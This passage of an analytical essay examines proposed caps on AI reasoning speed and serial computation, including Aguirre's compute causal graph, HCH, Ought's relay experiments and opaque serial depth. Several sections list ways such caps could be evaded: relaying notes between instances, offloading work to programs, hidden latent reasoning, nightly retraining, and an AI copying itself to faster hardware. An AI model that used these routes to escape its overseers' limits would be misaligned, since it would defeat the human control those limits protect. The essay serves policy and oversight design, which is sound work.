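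Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, relays Aguirre's analogy for why speed matters, in which a human chief executive runs at one fiftieth of the company's speed. In one week of the executive's time, the company does almost a year of work, so it either makes most decisions without the executive or spends most of its time waiting. Aguirre argues that gaps in speed, complexity and depth of thought would together make human control impossible or meaningless. A speed limit addresses only the gap in speed.

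The proposal also contains a different kind of limit, a numerical cap of 10²⁰ operations per second. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* define a "compute causal graph" for each output of a system, containing every computation that could have changed that output. If one model's text goes into another's prompt, the graph includes both models' computation. The graph stops only where a human has significantly changed the input. The cap applies to all the computation the system adds to the graph between one output and the next, divided by the time between them.

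This cap limits breadth far more than serial speed. Suppose a model does 10¹² operations per token, the upper end of the range that *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* gives for leading models a few years ago. Two million connected instances, each writing 50 tokens per second, would reach the cap. A single chain could legally run at 100 million tokens per second under the same cap. The 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem together wrote about 410,000 tokens per second, which is 0.4% of the cap at the same number of operations per token. Only the separate speed limit in the chips would restrict serial reasoning, and Aguirre gives no number for it.

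### Speed and collective superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence in a 2014 book, which *Superintelligence 5* summarises for a reading group. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans can't do in practice, though it may be no faster.

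Bostrom thinks a speed superintelligence suits tasks with many steps that must be done in order, while a collective superintelligence suits tasks that split into parts or need many different skills and perspectives. He calls this a difference in "direct reach". These two forms and the third, quality superintelligence, have the same "indirect reach", because any of them could eventually build the others. A large enough collective of slow copies might therefore design a fast system, so a speed cap would also have to cover any system the copies built.

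The summary adds that speed is more versatile than numbers. Someone who thinks ten times as fast finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once find it only somewhat sooner. Similarly, one fast processor can do the work of ten slow ones by switching between their tasks, but the reverse isn't always possible. A possible exception is that a group brings more varied knowledge, though a fast thinker could also try different approaches one after another.

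### Superintelligence on slow hardware

*Slowed ASI*, an online post that builds on Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence, proposes running a very capable AI so slowly that people could check its reasoning as it went. It compares the result to a plant that takes 30 or 40 years to produce a theory as good as Einstein's relativity. Developers would begin training on ordinary computers, then move the system to hardware that physically can't run faster, such as DNA or reacting chemicals.

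The post multiplies the three forms together:

total intelligence = quality × speed × number of agents.

According to this formula, running ten times as many agents would cancel a tenfold slowdown, so the post suggests reducing the number of agents too. This is reasonable for a problem that can be split perfectly into parallel parts. In a long calculation that can't be split, the extra agents would recover almost none of the lost time, so a speed limit would achieve more than the formula implies.

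DNA is also an odd choice for limiting total intelligence, because DNA computers are slow but extremely parallel. In 1994, Leonard Adleman used one to find a route that visited each of seven points in a network once. The laboratory work took about a week, but trillions of molecules formed possible routes at the same time.

A commenter on the post thought it would be easier to slow down ordinary computers. Special hardware, however, would make it harder for the AI to copy itself to a faster machine, though it might write a version of itself that ran on one. The training plan weakens this protection because at least a partly trained version would already have run on fast hardware. The discussion also included a proposed test with current models, in which a weaker but faster model would try to supervise a stronger but slower one.

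### A tree of short-lived thinkers

An older design limits how long each thinker works but not the number of copies. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described it in January 2016 and called it HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". In it, a person named Hugh has a machine that answers questions exactly as Hugh would if he had access to the same machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on.

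Christiano wanted to define a person's considered judgement precisely. Developers could then try to approximate it by training models to imitate people. Researchers can record many people thinking for ten minutes, but very few thinking about one question for ten years. If a tree of ten-minute thinkers could match one person thinking for ten years, the short recordings would be enough to train on.

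The research organisation Ought studied this idea, and Ought's *Factored Cognition* gives a version with numbers. A person has 15 minutes to answer a question and can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies, who also have 15 minutes each. If those copies can delegate to 100 more each, and so on for three levels below the first person, the tree contains

1 + 100 + 10,000 + 1,000,000 = 1,010,101 thinkers.

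Together the thinkers do almost 29 years of thinking. How much of it is serial depends on how they ask their questions. If everyone sends out all 100 questions at once, the longest chain of dependent thinking passes through four thinkers and takes at most an hour. If everyone waits for each answer before asking the next question, the whole tree becomes one chain of almost 29 years. Ought's thought experiment allows this, because the copies work so fast that the person sees each answer immediately. A limit of 15 minutes per thinker permits both extremes.

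In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), Evan Hubinger worked out what HCH could solve in theory, assuming that a person can solve any problem in P and that the trained model answers every question perfectly. The tree can then solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory, by simulating a computer. Each person receives a question containing the full contents of the computer's memory, works out one step, and asks a copy to continue from the new contents.

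Hubinger's follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, avoids writing out the machine's memory, so it can be much larger. A typical question asks for the machine's state at step 1,000,000 and the symbol it is reading there. The person who receives it asks a few questions about step 999,999 and works out the answer from the replies. The questions stay short because even the step number 2¹⁰⁰ has only 31 digits. This version can solve the problems in EXP, which are those a computer can solve in exponential time. Another version lets questions point to stored text of any length and can solve every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve at all.

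These proofs show that capping each thinker hardly limits what the whole tree can do if the tree's depth is unlimited. They don't show that a wide tree can replace serial reasoning, because the chain of delegation is as long as the computation. A million steps take a million levels, so at one minute per level the answer would take almost two years.

Commenters raised two objections to the earlier proof. One is that no physical machine can be expected to solve problems outside P efficiently, so developers could never train the perfect model that the proof assumes. The other is that P is a poor description of what people can compute. A person can solve a very small case of a hard logic problem but can't multiply a trillion numbers together, even though that task is in P.

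### Programming in ten-minute turns

From September to November 2018, Ought tested a simpler version with people. In *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, Goldhaber and Evans describe how 103 volunteer programmers worked on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that require writing a program. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document and code editor, then handed over to someone who hadn't seen the problem.

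The players started 40 problems and solved four. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for a problem. The players worked for 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, but the time was spread unevenly, and only 25 problems had more than five players. The longest chain had 41 players and almost seven hours of work. It failed at least partly because of one wrong line of code that nobody could find in ten minutes. On another problem, 13 attempts produced an answer that was off by one part in a hundred million.

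A participant said they sometimes opened ten pages of notes with no clear next step and needed the full ten minutes to read them. Turns went better when an earlier player had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Some players used their turns only to tidy the notes.

Goldhaber and Evans call the experiment exploratory. They did not run a controlled comparison with people working alone, and practised players might have done better. The relay also had no parallel work, so it tested the handover between short sessions rather than a tree like HCH. In 2019, Ought ran experiments with software called Mosaic, which arranges subquestions in a tree and shows each participant only one.

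The results probably exaggerate how much handovers would hurt a language model's performance. Reading ten pages used up a player's whole turn, but a model can process a document of that length in parallel before it writes its first token. Errors like the one-line bug are a more general problem, since a model that receives wrong notes may also build on them.

### Notes, messages and hidden serial work

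A per-chain cap is the easiest to enforce, because the software that runs a model can count each chain's tokens and stop it at the limit. But the count restarts with every chain, so a model can continue a calculation past the limit by passing notes from one instance to the next. If each instance may write 10,000 tokens and uses 1,000 of them for a note, the earlier calculation of 60,000 tokens takes seven instances and 66,000 tokens, only 10% more than without the cap. The overhead is larger if the state of the calculation doesn't fit into a note. The cap does make supervision somewhat easier, because people can read the notes without reading all the reasoning.

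Aguirre's compute causal graph would be a good starting point for an end-to-end cap, which needs a record of which text fed into which. The rate cap adds up all the computation in a section of the graph, while an end-to-end cap would measure the longest path through the graph.

The rule would also need to define where the path starts and which steps count. An agent can write a short program that performs billions of operations in a row. A cap that counted only the program's tokens would miss almost all the serial work. Aguirre's graph also ends wherever a person makes a significant change to the input, so a company could restart the count by having staff make such changes to intermediate results.

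A cap on serial computation is hard to apply to training. Training is itself a long serial computation, so counting it would put practically every model over the limit. If the count started after training, a developer could train a model on its own findings every night. The weights would carry those findings forward, and the next day's chains of reasoning would begin where the last ones had stopped.

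A regulator enforcing a speed cap would have to measure each chain separately, because total output is a poor guide to a chain's speed. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* estimates that a large model needed about 20 milliseconds per token on the chips of the time, which limited a chain to about 50 tokens per second. In the same 20 milliseconds, the hardware could also produce the next token for many other chains. A total of 5,000 tokens per second could therefore come from 100 users with one chain each, or from one chain running 100 times as fast.

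A speed cap also doesn't ensure that people can keep up with many copies. Someone reading 250 words a minute without a break would need more than 700 years to read everything the Navier–Stokes agents wrote.

### Computation between tokens

A cap that counts tokens allows more reasoning if the model does more computation per token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure part of this computation with opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a system can do without an interpretable intermediate step. They treat the tokens of an ordinary transformer as interpretable, so its opaque serial depth is the depth of one pass through the network.

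Their simplest example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a simple function, which takes two sequential steps. Each unit in the second takes four steps: one to multiply its four inputs by weights, two to add the products in pairs, and one to apply the function. The output takes three, because it multiplies and adds in the same way but applies no function. The depth, or total number of sequential steps, is therefore 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

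The same method gives upper bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum text length. They are only upper bounds because a shallower circuit might compute the same function, and finding the shallowest one is generally infeasible. The last column multiplies each bound by 10,000 tokens:

| Gemma 3 model | Dependent operations per token, at most | Over a chain of 10,000 tokens, at most |
|---|---|---|
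| 1 billion parameters | 4,490 | 45 million |
| 4 billion | 6,206 | 62 million |
| 12 billion | 8,754 | 88 million |
| 27 billion | 11,662 | 117 million |

Other designs could raise the depth much further. A recurrent network passes an internal state from each token to the next, so its depth grows in proportion to the length of the text. With latent reasoning, a 27-billion-parameter model could perform over 100 million operations in a row by feeding its internal state back into its first layer 10,000 times, while a token counter stayed at zero. If a model can store internal states and read them later, its opaque depth has no fixed limit.

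Redwood Research has published a more detailed version by Sheffield and colleagues, who specify which steps count as readable. A model must first have learned to produce ordinary human material, such as text, code or images, at that step. Developers must not add new tokens without a human meaning, or train the model to use words as a code for its internal states. For a standard transformer, the depth is roughly

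layers × (4 log₂ width + log₂ text length + 17),

with both logarithms rounded up. The width is the number of values that represent each token inside the network. A model with 100 layers, a width of 16,384 and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of about 9,000. No open model with a chain of thought exceeds 17,000, and Sheffield and colleagues would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that.

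Written notes and text messages between agents don't increase this measure, however long the agents work, because the reasoning keeps passing through readable text. The measure therefore can't replace an end-to-end cap, but it could make such a cap more precise. A regulator could limit the product of the depth per token and the number of tokens on the longest path. A developer at the limit who doubled the depth by running every layer twice would then have to halve the number of tokens to stay within it.

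Even this product would miss some improvements. For example, a stronger model may have memorized a theorem that a weaker one of equal depth needs a thousand tokens to derive. The measure can also be too high. Sheffield and colleagues regard the large figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro as a flaw in their definition, because it comes from long series of operations that involve very little computation.

### Ten thousand steps for a million copies

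Suppose a law limits every system to 10,000 dependent steps from start to finish, and a developer runs a million copies. A step is either checking one decision in a plan or squaring one number.

The first task is to find the best plan with nine decisions and ten options for each, which makes a billion possible plans. The developer numbers a million copies from 000000 to 999999, and each copy uses the six digits of its number as its first six decisions. It then tries all 1,000 combinations of the last three, which takes 9,000 steps at nine steps per plan. Comparing the copies' best plans in pairs takes another 20 rounds, so the system finishes after 9,020 steps, compared with nine billion for a single instance.

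Each additional decision requires at least ten times as many copies. A plan with 20 decisions would take about 200 quadrillion copies, far more than anyone could run. If the copies could reliably recognise a good beginning, they could extend just the best partial plans, and the search for a 20-decision plan would need only a few hundred steps.

The second task is a million repeated squarings with a large modulus. One copy performs the first 10,000 and reaches the limit with 1% of the work done. The other 999,999 copies can't start at a later squaring, because each squaring needs the result of the one before it. The extra copies barely help unless the developer can factor the modulus.

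The other two caps give different results for the same tasks:

| Cap | A billion short plans | A million squarings |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 steps per chain | Finishes with a million copies | Finishes with a relay of 100 instances |
| 10,000 steps end to end | Finishes after 9,020 steps | Stops after 10,000 squarings |
| 50 steps per second | Finishes in 3 minutes with a million copies | Finishes in about 5 hours 33 minutes |

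All this assumes the rule counts the steps of outside tools. If it doesn't, an instance can write a short program for the squarings, and a processor like the one that solved the LCS35 puzzle would finish them in under two seconds.

### Reasons for and against a cap

One reason for a speed cap is that AI could become much faster than people even without becoming much more intelligent. Gwern, in *LLMs can be faster*, points out that no law of nature makes a human-level AI think at human speed, and recommends chips built for fast token generation, such as Groq's, for a sense of what is possible. An engineer commenting on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* estimated that dedicated hardware could run a model about a million times as fast as a brain. The post's author called the estimate speculative, partly because signals need time to cross such a large machine.

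A cap of 50 tokens per second would also leave many ordinary uses unaffected, because it is several times faster than people read and a company could serve any number of customers at that speed. People have long used managers, auditors and courts to oversee organisations with thousands of members who think at human speed, but they have no experience of overseeing one whose members each do a year's thinking in a week.

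The case for capping only speed is stronger if extra copies are a poor substitute for it. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 5*, one commenter estimated that the number of scientists grew by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while the number of significant advances hardly changed. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. A graphene researcher said the field had gone from simple measurements to extremely difficult ones within a few years. The historical figures could mean that extra scientists add little or that the remaining problems are harder, so they don't show how much a larger group would achieve on a fixed problem.

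A cap would also delay medical research and the repair of security flaws as much as anything dangerous, unless the rule made exceptions. Merging parallel chains could recover some of the lost time. It sped up reasoning by a factor of roughly two to four in the mathematics experiments, but usually used more computation in total. Because anyone who ignored the cap would gain an advantage, Aguirre wants an agreement that includes at least the United States and China, verified through the few companies that make advanced chips.

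Verification would be difficult even with their help. Some schemes restrict communication between servers, because conventional training exchanges far more data than ordinary use does. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* concludes that current prototypes would probably be ineffective, since reinforcement learning consists largely of running the model and needs little communication. Such restrictions would have the same weakness if used to enforce a cap on serial reasoning. A note of 1,000 tokens takes up about 4 kilobytes, so even a very slow connection could carry the notes that copies pass along in a relay.

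Compute tracking may also miss fast chips. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* explains that the usual tracking measures how quickly a chip can read from separate high-bandwidth memory. Groq and Cerebras build the memory into the chip, so this measure doesn't describe their chips. Gwern recommends watching these chips, among others, for high serial speed.

Aguirre acknowledges that limits on computation would become harder to maintain. Cheaper hardware would bring smaller and smaller clusters under the rules, and better algorithms might require lower limits. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed for a given level of image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, a fixed amount of computation would achieve about 100 times as much after five years. Monitoring would also raise objections about privacy, even if regulators saw only usage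 figures and not the models or their data.

Developers could respond to a cap by adding copies. Aguirre's rate cap would restrict this if the copies fed into the same output, but a rule that didn't limit the number of copies would not. Christiano hoped that enough short-lived thinkers, delegating to one another, could do as well as one person who thinks for a very long time. If that works, a per-chain cap would fail, because developers could get around it by having copies delegate in the same way.
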